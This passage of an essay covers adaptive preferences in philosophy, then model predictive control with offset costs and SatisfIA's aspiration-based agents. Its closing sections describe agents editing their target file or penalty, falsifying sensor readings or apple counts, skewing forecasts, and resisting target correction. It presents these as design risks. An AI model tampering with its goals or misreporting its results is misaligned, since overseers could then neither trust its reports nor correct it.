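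Elster thinks character planning is good for a person's autonomy, or at least doesn't harm it as sour grapes does. In both cases people change what they want after noticing what they can't have, so he needs a way to tell them apart. He says the fox tends to give up more than his situation requires and belittles what he can't have. A planner is more likely to aim for exactly what is possible and to find new value in it.

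Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, treats these as symptoms and finds three possible tests in Elster's text, none of which works as it stands. One is that sour grapes is a "purely causal process", while in character planning a person deliberately shapes their own character. But character planning has causes too, so this test doesn't distinguish the two.

Another test, whether the change happens unconsciously or "behind the back" of the person, seems too broad. People rarely decide to become hungry or sleepy, and it would be odd to say that wanting dinner threatens their autonomy.

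Elster also describes the difference as one between drives and meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes has a meta-preference. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin similarly defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them in light of higher-order ones. Colburn replies with a case from Marilyn Friedman. A woman raised to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wants to be rid of such disobedient wishes. If she gives them up because of this higher-order wish, she counts as a character planner by this test. Yet she may want to be obedient only because her society gives independent women so few options, and Friedman thinks she might be freer if she took her dislike of washing the dishes seriously.

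Elster defines autonomy only as whatever remains after we remove the desires that processes like sour grapes have shaped. Colburn objects that this is circular, because we can't then use autonomy to explain what is wrong with sour grapes.

On his own definition, autonomous people decide for themselves what is valuable and live accordingly. People fail to decide for themselves if their desires have a covert explanation, meaning one that would no longer explain the desires if they knew about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice-cream adverts during a film, and the audience comes out wanting ice cream. Someone who finds out about the adverts may still want ice cream, but will either have another reason for wanting it or regard the desire as an unwelcome craving.

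The fox, like the audience, can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he sees that his only reason for believing it is that he can't reach them. The pianist, by contrast, can tell anyone why she took up teaching without making the explanation less true.

Colburn's test is useful because people can try it on themselves, by stating why they gave something up and seeing whether they still feel the same about it. But people can also pass the test in terrible circumstances. In a note, Colburn discusses David Zimmerman's worry about self-abnegation, in which someone whose options are drastically limited deliberately gets rid of every desire that makes them unhappy. Nothing about this is hidden from the person. Colburn also requires that they would judge the new aims valuable on reflection, but a prisoner with no prospect of release might well do so.

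In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Luc Bovens (1992) looks at the preferences people end up with instead of how they got them. He argues that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and that sour grapes doesn't. As Colburn explains it, the planner may revise the reasons behind a ranking, while the fox changes his mind only about one item. For example, someone who can't afford a flat with a garden might decide that the flat was no good but still count a garden as an advantage elsewhere. That inconsistency is the sign of sour grapes. Zimmerman objects that Bovens overlooks some important kinds of adaptation. We can imagine, for instance, that she unconsciously came to dislike all gardens, which would make her preferences coherent without any character planning.

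### The case for wanting less

Epictetus, a Stoic philosopher who had been a slave, taught his students to separate what is up to them, such as their judgements and desires, from what isn't, such as their health and reputation. He advised them to want events to happen the way they actually do, instead of demanding that events match their wishes. This is like setting a thermostat to whatever temperature the room already is. But the Stoics kept one target fixed, which was to act well.

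William James gave the same idea a formula in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), in a passage that Futility Closet's *Two Solutions* (2025) reprints:

self-esteem = success / pretensions

James uses "pretensions" to mean what people back themselves to be and do. People can raise the fraction by achieving more or by claiming less, and he writes that "to give up pretensions is as blessed a relief as to get them gratified".

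Suppose a writer hopes to publish twelve stories and publishes six, so her ratio is 0.5. Publishing three more would raise it to 9 / 12, or 0.75. Lowering her hopes to eight stories would also raise it to 0.75, or 6 / 8. If she hoped for only six, the ratio would be 1.

She could lower her hope further, to three stories, which makes her ratio 2, or to one, which makes it 6. A one-sided error reaches zero when the target falls to six and can't shrink further, but James's fraction keeps growing as pretensions approach zero. Someone who took it literally would aim far below what they could do, which is the overshooting that Elster sees in the fox. James probably didn't intend such precision. A longer version of the passage, quoted in Mockingbird (2016) from James's shorter textbook, begins with the thought that people who attempt nothing can't fail and so can't feel humiliated.

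The formula also describes how people feel about themselves, which may differ from how well their lives are going. The writer with a ratio of 6 has published the same six stories as before. The relief may still be real and worth having, and people who find it easier to let go of unattainable goals report a slightly better quality of life. But some philosophers think a theory of welfare should not treat this relief as equivalent to getting what the person originally wanted.

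### Contentment as a measure of welfare

Elster used the fox to show a problem for utilitarians who judge social choices by how far people get what they want. On their theory, keeping the fox away from the grapes does him no harm, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he expects never to get them, so it is hard to justify keeping him away by his preferences.

Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* names the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum among the critics of adaptive preferences. They make a related objection about poverty and oppression. They judge a life by what the person is able to do and be, such as whether she can eat well or move about safely. People who have gone without these things for a long time often learn to expect little, so a survey of their satisfaction will understate how badly off they are.

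Imagine two villages that drink equally dirty water and have equally sick children. People in the first, which had a clean well until last year, rate their water 2 out of 10. People in the second, which has never had clean water, rate theirs 7. An official who spends money where people are least satisfied will repair the first village's well and do nothing for the second. The bank's managers made a similar mistake when they planned hiring with a standard that had already fallen.

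Sen and Nussbaum can accept that a woman in the second village may be wise not to spend her days longing for clean water she can't get, and that Epictetus's advice might help her. But her calm is no reason for the official to leave her without a well. A lowered desire can be sensible for the person who has it and still mislead anyone who uses it to decide what she is owed.

But an official who sets people's stated preferences aside may overrule someone who is right. If a man who uses a wheelchair says that his life is going well, an observer who can't imagine what his life is like may wrongly assume that he has lowered his standards. Sen and Nussbaum's approach also requires somebody to decide which abilities matter, and that person's background will shape the decision.

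### Bruckner's defence of the fox's cousins

Donald Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that philosophers have dismissed too many preferences as sour grapes. Bruckner claims that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and he uses the person's own appraisal to tell these from the bad ones. For example, a woman who grew up in a fishing town far from any university may go to work on a boat and come to love it, though she might have preferred another job if she had known about it. If she thinks about her life at sea and endorses it, then by Bruckner's test we have no reason to call her preference irrational.

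This seems right about most ordinary lives, because everyone forms their preferences from a limited set of options. If having limited options were enough to discredit a preference, we would have to dismiss nearly all of them.

Friedman's obedient wife is a harder case, since she may endorse her obedience when she thinks about it. Bruckner could require deeper reflection, in which she considers where her attitude came from and learns about other ways to live. But if the test requires full knowledge of every alternative, the woman on the boat will fail it, along with almost everyone else. Bruckner accepts that philosophers still have to work out how much reflection is enough.

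Colburn would also ask whether each woman could keep her preference once she knew what explained it. The woman on the boat can say, "I love this work, and I know I found it because there was little else to do", without loving the work any less. The wife might find it harder to go on valuing obedience if she believed she did so only because she had no alternative. If she could acknowledge this calmly and still value obedience, neither Colburn nor Bruckner would have much to object to.

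Some philosophers conclude that adaptation is the wrong thing to worry about. If a life of obedience is bad for the wife, it would presumably still be bad if she had chosen it from a hundred options, and the lack of a university doesn't make fishing worse for the other woman if fishing is good for her. On this view, we should ask whether the life is good and whether anyone is wronging the person who lives it. The fact that a preference was formed by adaptation matters only as a clue to the answers.

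### A pill for a frustrated desire

Unlike the fox, a person can sometimes decide whether to lose a desire, and imagining a pill that removes it makes that choice easier to examine. The pill would work without the person's understanding, but that alone wouldn't make it a case of sour grapes. Colburn mentions someone who fails to change her character openly and so asks an expert to change it using hidden techniques. She still makes that decision herself, knowing what she is choosing.

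Two people could each take a pill that removes a desire. A former smoker still craves cigarettes and wishes he didn't. A woman is sick with worry about a friend who is missing on a mountain. She can do nothing to help, but the pill would make her stop caring whether her friend lives. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10. Each option gets one score based on the person's present desires and another based on the desires they would have after choosing it.

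| Desire | Option | Score by present desires | Score by later desires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving for cigarettes | Keep it | 2 | 3 |
| Craving for cigarettes | Take the pill | 8 | 9 |
| Concern for the friend | Keep it | 8 | 4 |
| Concern for the friend | Take the pill | 3 | 9 |

If both people judge by their present desires, the smoker takes the pill and the woman worried about her friend refuses it. He won't smoke in either case, so he loses only an unwanted craving. She dislikes the worry, but she also wants to be someone who cares about her friend. She decides the way the realistic agent does, and Everitt and colleagues proved that this agent's present goal survives any edit it chooses. As the smoker's case shows, a person has many desires, and the others may give him good reason to drop one.

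If they judge each option by the desires that it leaves them with, both take the pill, as a hedonistic agent would. This way of judging can favour a pill even when nobody is suffering. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a happy person who could take a pill that makes them abandon their goals, career and loved ones but gives them more well-being over their lifetime. The essay argues that if this person would rather honour their present attachments, taking the pill could be worse for them. Someone who judges only by later desires can't agree, because the person will be delighted with the result after taking the pill.

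It would be a mistake, though, to ignore later desires completely. People who become parents often come to value things they didn't value before, and they have to live with the decision. Richard Pettigrew wrote a book on this problem after a long period of trying to decide whether to adopt a child. As Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, puts it, a person who faces such a choice should treat themselves as a collective of selves with different values. The different selves' scores then go into a weighted total. With one present self and one later self, and a weight w between 0 and 1 for the present self, the calculation is

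total = w × present score + (1 − w) × later score

Keeping the craving gives the smoker a score of 3 − w, and taking the pill gives him 9 − w, so he should take it whatever the weight w is. Keeping her concern gives the woman a score of 4 + 4w, and taking the pill gives her 9 − 6w, so she should refuse it if w is above one half and take it if w is below.

This fits the common feeling that the first case is easy and the second is hard. But the answer to the second depends on a weight that someone has to choose, and on whether the two selves' scores belong on the same scale. If later scores had no upper limit, taking the pill would always be the better choice if the pill were strong enough. Even with a weight of 0.9 on her present desires, the woman should stop caring about her friend if her later self would score the result above 49. It is also odd to count the scores of a self who will exist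 only if she takes the pill. But whether the parent that Pettigrew might become will exist also depends on his choice, and it seems reasonable to count that self's scores.

### Desires about a whole life

Derek Parfit found a related difficulty in theories on which the best life for someone is the one that best fulfils their desires. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with a very strong desire for another injection. The injection brings no pleasure, and the desire is painful only if it goes unfulfilled for an hour. He will give you all the drug you need for the rest of your life.

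If we add up fulfilled desires, the drug makes a life much better. A desire with a strength of 10 that you fulfil every day for 40 years adds 10 × 365 × 40, or 146,000 points. Yet hardly anyone would want the drug. Parfit prefers to count only global desires, which are about a large part of one's life or the whole of it. The 146,000 points then don't matter, because most people, comparing a life with the addiction and a life without it, would choose the one without.

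By the same standard, the smoker can reasonably take his pill, because he would like his life as a whole to contain less craving. The woman will refuse if she wants a life in which her friends matter to her even when this hurts. Someone who values peace of mind above every attachment could reasonably take the pill, and a few of Epictetus's students might have done so.

The philosopher Christoph Fehige has another explanation of why the drug is no gift. He thinks a fulfilled desire is good only in that it isn't frustrated, so creating a desire and then fulfilling it does no good. The drug would be worth 0 instead of 146,000. But he still counts frustration as bad, and the woman can remove hers by taking the pill. So Fehige can explain why you should turn down the addiction, but he would need another reason for her to keep caring about her friend.

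Global desires can change too. A slightly different pill might leave the woman wanting a whole life without attachments, and the wife in Friedman's example might sincerely want a whole life of obedience. If a pill changes global desires, we again have to ask whether to judge it by the old ones or the new ones, and there are no higher-level desires to appeal to. The student with a hierarchy of goals had the same problem with the top goal.

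### What a desire aims at

All these views face the question of whether it is just as reasonable to change your desires to fit the world as to change the world to fit your desires. Heathwood (2024) asks this about a person's own good in *From the Perspective of Prudence*. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* examines the same two options as a problem for utilitarians who want to satisfy preferences. It uses the usual definition, on which a preference is satisfied exactly when its content is true, whether or not the person knows or feels anything.

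A natural answer is that a desire aims at its object, not at its own satisfaction. The woman wants her friend to be safe. She doesn't want just any satisfied desire about her friend. Suppose a more sinister pill made her want her friend to stay lost on the mountain. If the friend never came back, the woman would have a satisfied desire, perhaps as strong as the one she has now. Anyone who thinks desires aim at their own satisfaction has to count that outcome as equal to a rescue.

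In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Krister Bykvist distinguishes two desire-based theories of well-being. One gives value to the object x that a person wants, and the other gives value to the combined state in which the person wants x and x is the case. A person can bring about the combined state by changing either the world or the desire. If value belongs to the object, changing the desire achieves nothing. Bykvist uses the object version, although he says his theory could easily take the other form.

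The object version is convincing about the friend, but it doesn't cover every desire. We want many things only if we'll still want them when we get them. Someone who wants curry tonight, for example, has normally lost nothing if they stop wanting it in the afternoon. Cravings are a separate exception, because if the smoker wants a cigarette mainly to stop the craving, a pill that stops it gives him what he wanted.

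The object version also gives the woman less guidance than it seems to. It explains why the pill would not fulfil her desire for her friend's safety. But since she can't help, worrying makes her friend no safer, so that desire doesn't favour either option. If she could join a search party, and would stay at home after taking the pill, the desire would be reason enough to refuse. If she has no such chance to help, her reasons for refusing have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from her wish to be a loyal friend. Without that wish, relief from the worry would be reason enough to take the pill. The cold thermostat was in much the same position when fuel cost too much to be worth burning.

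Desires that people outgrow raise another difficulty. Suppose a boy of six unconditionally wants to drive trains when he grows up, but at forty he is a contented dentist. If the boy's desire still counts, the dentist has failed to fulfil it, and he would be better off in one respect if he applied to a railway. Few people would believe this. They accept that desires can lapse, so the woman's pill must be wrong for some reason other than the loss of her desire.

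One difference is that the boy learned what driving trains involves and discovered other work he liked more. The woman would stop caring without learning anything about her friend. If she found out that her friend had been stealing from her for years, she might reasonably care less, and she could say why.

This can't be the whole answer, because the pianist with the injured hand also learned nothing bad about playing the piano, only that she could no longer do it. That is a good reason to stop practising, and to stop longing to play if she can manage it. But she would be making the fox's mistake if she decided that playing well was never worth the effort. She can still think it worthwhile, teach, and go to other people's concerts.

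## Controllers that may choose their target within limits

The injured pianist can aim to teach well while still thinking that playing well is worthwhile. Engineers design some controllers in a similar way. These controllers work towards a target they can reach from their current state, but they also keep the operator's target and incur a penalty for the distance between the two.

The method is a form of model predictive control. At each step, the controller uses a model of the system to plan a short sequence of actions that respects the system's limits. It carries out the first action, then plans again from the new state. The standard version can fail when an operator changes the target, because the controller may find no plan that reaches the new target in so few steps. In *MPC for tracking piecewise constant references for constrained linear systems*, Limon, Alvarado and colleagues (2008)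 solved this by letting the controller choose an intermediate target along with its actions.

### A penalty for settling for less

For a single quantity such as temperature, the controller minimises

cost = sum over the plan of [ q × (x − s)² + r × (u − u_s)² ] + p × (x_end − s)² + t × (s − g)²

Here x is the predicted temperature, x_end is its value at the end of the plan, s is the intermediate target and g is the given target. The heating is u, and u_s is the heating that would hold the room at s. The weights q, r, p and t are positive. The last term is the offset cost, which penalises the controller for choosing a target other than the given one.

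Suppose the room is stuck at 12 degrees and the given target is 20. If we leave out the heating and keep one weight, k, the controller has to choose the s that minimises

(12 − s)² + k × (s − 20)²

The answer is s = (12 + 20k) / (1 + k).

| k | Chosen target | Remaining error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 32 |
| 9 | 19.2 | 7.2 | 57.6 |

When k is 0, this controller is the thermostat that sets its target to 12 and has no error. When k is positive, some error remains, and no target brings the total penalty to zero while the room is cold.

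The shape of the penalty also matters. A squared penalty is very small near 20, so the controller always moves its target at least slightly. If the penalty is c × |s − 20|, the controller chooses 16 when c is 8, but exactly 20 once c reaches 16. Krupa, Köhler and colleagues (2024) describe the general result in *Model predictive control for tracking using artificial references*. If the penalty rises steeply enough with distance from the original target, the controller recovers the locally optimal behaviour of a standard controller, which an intermediate target would otherwise disturb.

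### What changes when the heater works

In the stuck room, k determines where the target ends up, but if the controller can heat the room, k mostly determines how fast the temperature reaches 20.

Suppose the heater can add up to 2 degrees per step and the room keeps its temperature. The controller plans one step ahead, and the plan has to end at the intermediate target, so the target can be at most 2 degrees above the present temperature. Ignoring any penalty for heating, the room warms like this:

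| Step | k = 0 | k = 0.01 | k = 1 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 12 | 12.08 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 12 | 12.16 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 12 | 12.24 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 12 | 12.31 | 19 | 19.8 |
| 5 | 12 | 12.39 | 19.5 | 19.98 |

Even with k at 0.01, the room gets as close to 20 as we like, but the remaining gap takes about 70 steps to halve. The room stays cold only if k = 0.

The controller can't settle at any temperature below 20 degrees. Suppose k is 1 and both the room and the intermediate target are at 16. The total cost is 16, all of it offset cost. Raising the target to 17 creates an error cost of 1 but cuts the offset cost to 9, for a total of 10. In general, raising the target by a small amount d adds d² to the error cost and cuts the offset cost by roughly 2k × d × (the gap between the target and 20). When d is small enough, the cut is larger than d², so the total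 cost falls.

Limon and colleagues prove this for linear systems with several quantities. They first show that the lowest achievable cost falls at every step by at least the weighted squared distance between the state and the intermediate target, so that distance must shrink to zero. They then show that the state can rest at the intermediate target only if the intermediate and given targets are the same.

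The proof requires an accurate model, a controller that can stabilise the system, positive weights, and a starting state in which at least one permitted plan exists. Each plan must also end in a state from which a simple backup rule could take the system to the intermediate target and hold it there without breaking any limits.

The penalty for heating doesn't change the final temperature, because it applies only to the difference between the current heating and the heating needed to hold the intermediate target. If the owner also wants to save fuel, the designer has to include the fuel bill in the cost function. Krupa and colleagues describe a version for economic goals in which the offset cost must be large enough, not just positive, to guarantee that the system converges.

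### Targets that are out of reach

If the system can't hold the given target, the controller takes it to the reachable point with the lowest offset cost:

best reachable target = the reachable y that minimises offset cost(y − g)

Krupa and colleagues require the offset cost to be convex (roughly bowl-shaped) and to have a single lowest point among the reachable targets.

The example of the room stuck at 12 needs correcting, because in the full method the controller may choose only targets it can reach. With a broken heater, it would have to choose 12 whatever k was. Its tracking error would be zero, just as if 20 were no longer its goal. But it would still have an offset cost of 64k, and it would start to warm the room as soon as somebody repaired the heater and updated the model. An active inference agent that had learned to prefer the cold would leave the heater off. An operator therefore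 needs to check the offset cost as well as the tracking error to judge how well the controller is doing.

In a simulation by Limon and colleagues, the controller could hold any target between −4.95 and 4.95. They set the target to 4.95, then to −5.5, which was out of range, and then to 2. The system reached the first and third targets and got as close as it could to the second. The failure at −5.5 did not carry over to the next target because the controller recalculates its intermediate target at each step from the present state and the given target. The bank's officers had no such fixed reference, so each lowered standard became the starting point for the next.

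Designers decide what "closest" means when they choose the offset cost. In *MPC for tracking with optimal closed-loop performance*, Ferramosca, Limon and colleagues allow a general offset cost and prove that the system settles at the steady state that minimizes it. Suppose a museum wants 20 degrees and 50 percent humidity, but its equipment can maintain only 20 degrees with 60 percent, 18 degrees with 50 percent, or points on the line between them. If the squared errors count equally, the controller settles at about 18.1 degrees and 50.4 percent. If the squared temperature error counts a hundred times as much, it settles at 19.6 degrees and 58 percent.

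A controller can also get stuck when the reachable points don't form a convex set. For example, a robot whose charger is behind a wall may drive up to the wall and stop, because every route around the wall first takes it further from the charger. As one remedy, Krupa and colleagues discuss measuring the offset along the shortest possible path instead of in a straight line, so that each step around the wall counts as progress.

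They also list laboratory tests of the nonlinear versions on a system of four water tanks, a robot arm that avoids collisions and a fleet of miniature race cars. Case studies of the wider family of methods include automatic insulin injection and the heating and ventilation of buildings. In their insulin example, the target is a range of blood glucose levels with no preferred value inside it.

### Aspirations that have to average out

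An offset cost still gives the controller something to minimise. SatisfIA, a project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that don't maximise or minimise their main objective. Its researchers consider maximising unsafe unless the objective perfectly matches what people want. They give the agent an aspiration, which is a value or range for the expected total of some quantity, such as the number of apples it gathers. The expected total is the average over many repetitions of the task.

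The agent revises its aspiration at every step, under a rule that prevents it from simply lowering it:

aspiration now = average of (amount gained in this step + aspiration afterwards)

Suppose an agent has an aspiration of 8 apples, and a fair coin decides which orchard it may enter. After heads it could gather between 2 and 10 apples, and after tails between 6 and 14. Before the toss, it could therefore aim for any average between 4 and 12. Its aspiration of 8 is halfway along this range, so it aims for the halfway point in whichever orchard it enters. That is 6 apples after heads and 10 after tails, which still average 8.

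An agent that dropped to 6 after heads but stayed at 8 after tails would average only 7, which the rule forbids. The bank's standard drifted down in a similar way.

An agent that subtracts what it has gained so far and aims for the remainder can miss its target on average. *aspiration based q learning*, an account of a student project under Heitzig's supervision, gives an example in which the agent aims for 10. If its first action brings 15, it can't give back the extra 5, so it ends with 15. If the first action brings 1, it gathers the missing 9 and ends with 10. Its average is 12.5. To average 10, it would have to settle for a total of 5 in the second case, if the environment allows that.

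Aiming for a fixed fraction of the best result at each step doesn't work either. In another example from the project, an agent that aims halfway between the worst and best options reaches a valuable state half the time and then collects half of the 20 available there, so it averages 5. The halfway point between the worst and best totals is 10.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. For instance, a user could ask for ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, at no more than one euro each. The aspiration is then a region that must contain the expected totals. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent will meet any feasible aspiration of this kind if the environment is finite and never returns to an earlier state, and the agent knows its transition probabilities.

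When there is only one quantity to control, the agent first picks any action it likes. If that action would take the average too high or too low, the agent randomises between it and an action that misses in the other direction. Suppose the aspiration is 8, the preferred action allows no less than 10, and the alternative allows no more than 4. The agent takes the preferred action with probability 2/3, because 10 × 2/3 + 4 × 1/3 = 8.

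Because the agent is free to choose its action, designers can add safety criteria. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that resemble what a human would do, or avoiding states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable. They advise against maximising any of these criteria, since that could bring back the problems they want to avoid.

An agent can meet its target on average and still give poor results on a particular day. Gathering nothing half the time and 16 apples the other half also averages 8. Revising the aspiration can also spread results out, since two unlucky tosses might lower the aspiration from 8 to 6 and then to 4. Dima and colleagues propose choosing actions that keep the variation small, but their guarantee covers only the average.

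### Tests with learning agents

*aspiration based q learning* adapted standard reinforcement learning algorithms to this kind of goal. *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the project as part of a final-year bachelor's internship. The results were promising in bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs, but poor in more complex environments.

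Simple subtraction gave more stable results than rescaling the aspiration, even though only rescaling keeps the aspiration feasible in theory. This is probably because rescaling needs accurate estimates of the most and least the agent could gain. An ordinary learner only has to identify the best action, so it can choose well even if all its estimates are too low.

Early in training, the agents' low estimates of what their actions would bring also led them to meet their aspirations by choosing the actions with the highest return, which the method was supposed to avoid. With longer training, rescaling matched subtraction in one variant, but the agents still did poorly on an empty grid that they only had to cross.

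Dima and colleagues planned with a known model, so they didn't face this problem. Their simulations mostly measured how much computation their method needed. They generated 1,000 random environments for each number of quantities from one to eight and counted the attempts their search needed to find suitable reference policies, which mark out what the agent can achieve. The average was below 2d + 1 attempts for d quantities. They also recorded one run on a 5-by-5 grid, in which the aspiration narrowed smoothly to a point inside the region where it began. Neither simulation tested whether such agents behave more safely than maximisers in a realistic task.

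### The original target must be out of the agent's reach

The 2008 controller chooses the intermediate target, but the given target and the weights are fixed inputs. The offset cost works only because the controller can't change those inputs. If the controller in the stuck room could also choose the given target, it would set both targets to 12 and have a total cost of zero. It could also reach zero by setting k to 0.

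A designer might try to prevent this by also penalizing the distance between the given target and a third number, fixed at 20. With all weights at 1, the controller would choose an intermediate target of about 14.7 and change the given target to about 17.3. The error between the room and the intermediate target would be 2.7 degrees, compared with 4 degrees when the given target was fixed at 20. Each additional target the controller can adjust makes it easier to reduce the error without changing the room, and the last number must still be one the controller can't change.

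An ordinary heating controller already meets this condition because it searches only over heating plans and intermediate targets. A more general agent that can run programs might find the file containing its given target. An agent using current-reward-function optimisation would leave the file alone, while a hedonistic agent would change it and also remove the penalty. The penalty for using Metoyer's reset button likewise depended on the agents being unable to edit it.

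Protecting the target and the penalty doesn't protect the sensor, so a capable controller might still falsify its temperature reading. An aspiration-based agent may also falsify its apple count if its aspiration refers to the count. An agent that aims for 8 apples has no reason to report a million, but it could meet its aspiration by reporting 8 without picking any.

Aspiration-based agents also depend on an accurate model of the world. Suppose the agent with the coin believes it could gather up to 14 apples after tails, when the true limit is 8. It still accepts 6 after heads because it expects to make up the difference after tails, but then it gets only 8. Its true average is 7, although it calculates an average of 8. An agent that could edit its forecasts could therefore lower its real standard without changing its aspiration, by always forecasting better results in the cases that haven't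 happened yet.

### The original target must be worth keeping

Suppose the owner of the room types 26 instead of 20, and the heater can't get the room above 23. The controller will hold the room at 23, which is 3 degrees too warm for the owner, but treat it as 3 degrees too cold. A higher offset cost would only increase the penalty for departing from the mistaken setting. Like Meadows's advice to hold goals absolute, the controller provides no way to find out that a goal is wrong.

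Somebody outside the loop therefore has to be able to correct the target, which is easy with the 2008 controller. *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023) explains that the external target appears only in the offset cost, so the controller still has a feasible plan after the target changes. Unlike the rock collector, the controller also has no incentive to resist the change, because its model doesn't include the operator and it plans as if the target will stay the same.

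In large plants, a separate program often calculates the target. In the economic version that Krupa and colleagues describe, the controller must recalculate the best operating point whenever prices or other economic conditions change. This corrects a target that has become too expensive, but only as measured by the economic cost that the designers defined.

An aspiration can also be wrong because the user asks for 8 apples but wants at least 8. The agent will aim for 6 after heads even if it could gather 10, because it is aiming for an average of 8 and expects to gather more than that after tails. The user can avoid this by giving a range from 8 to the highest achievable average. But Dima and colleagues point out that the range may narrow as the agent acts, so an agent that began with no upper limit may later stop short of the most it could gather.
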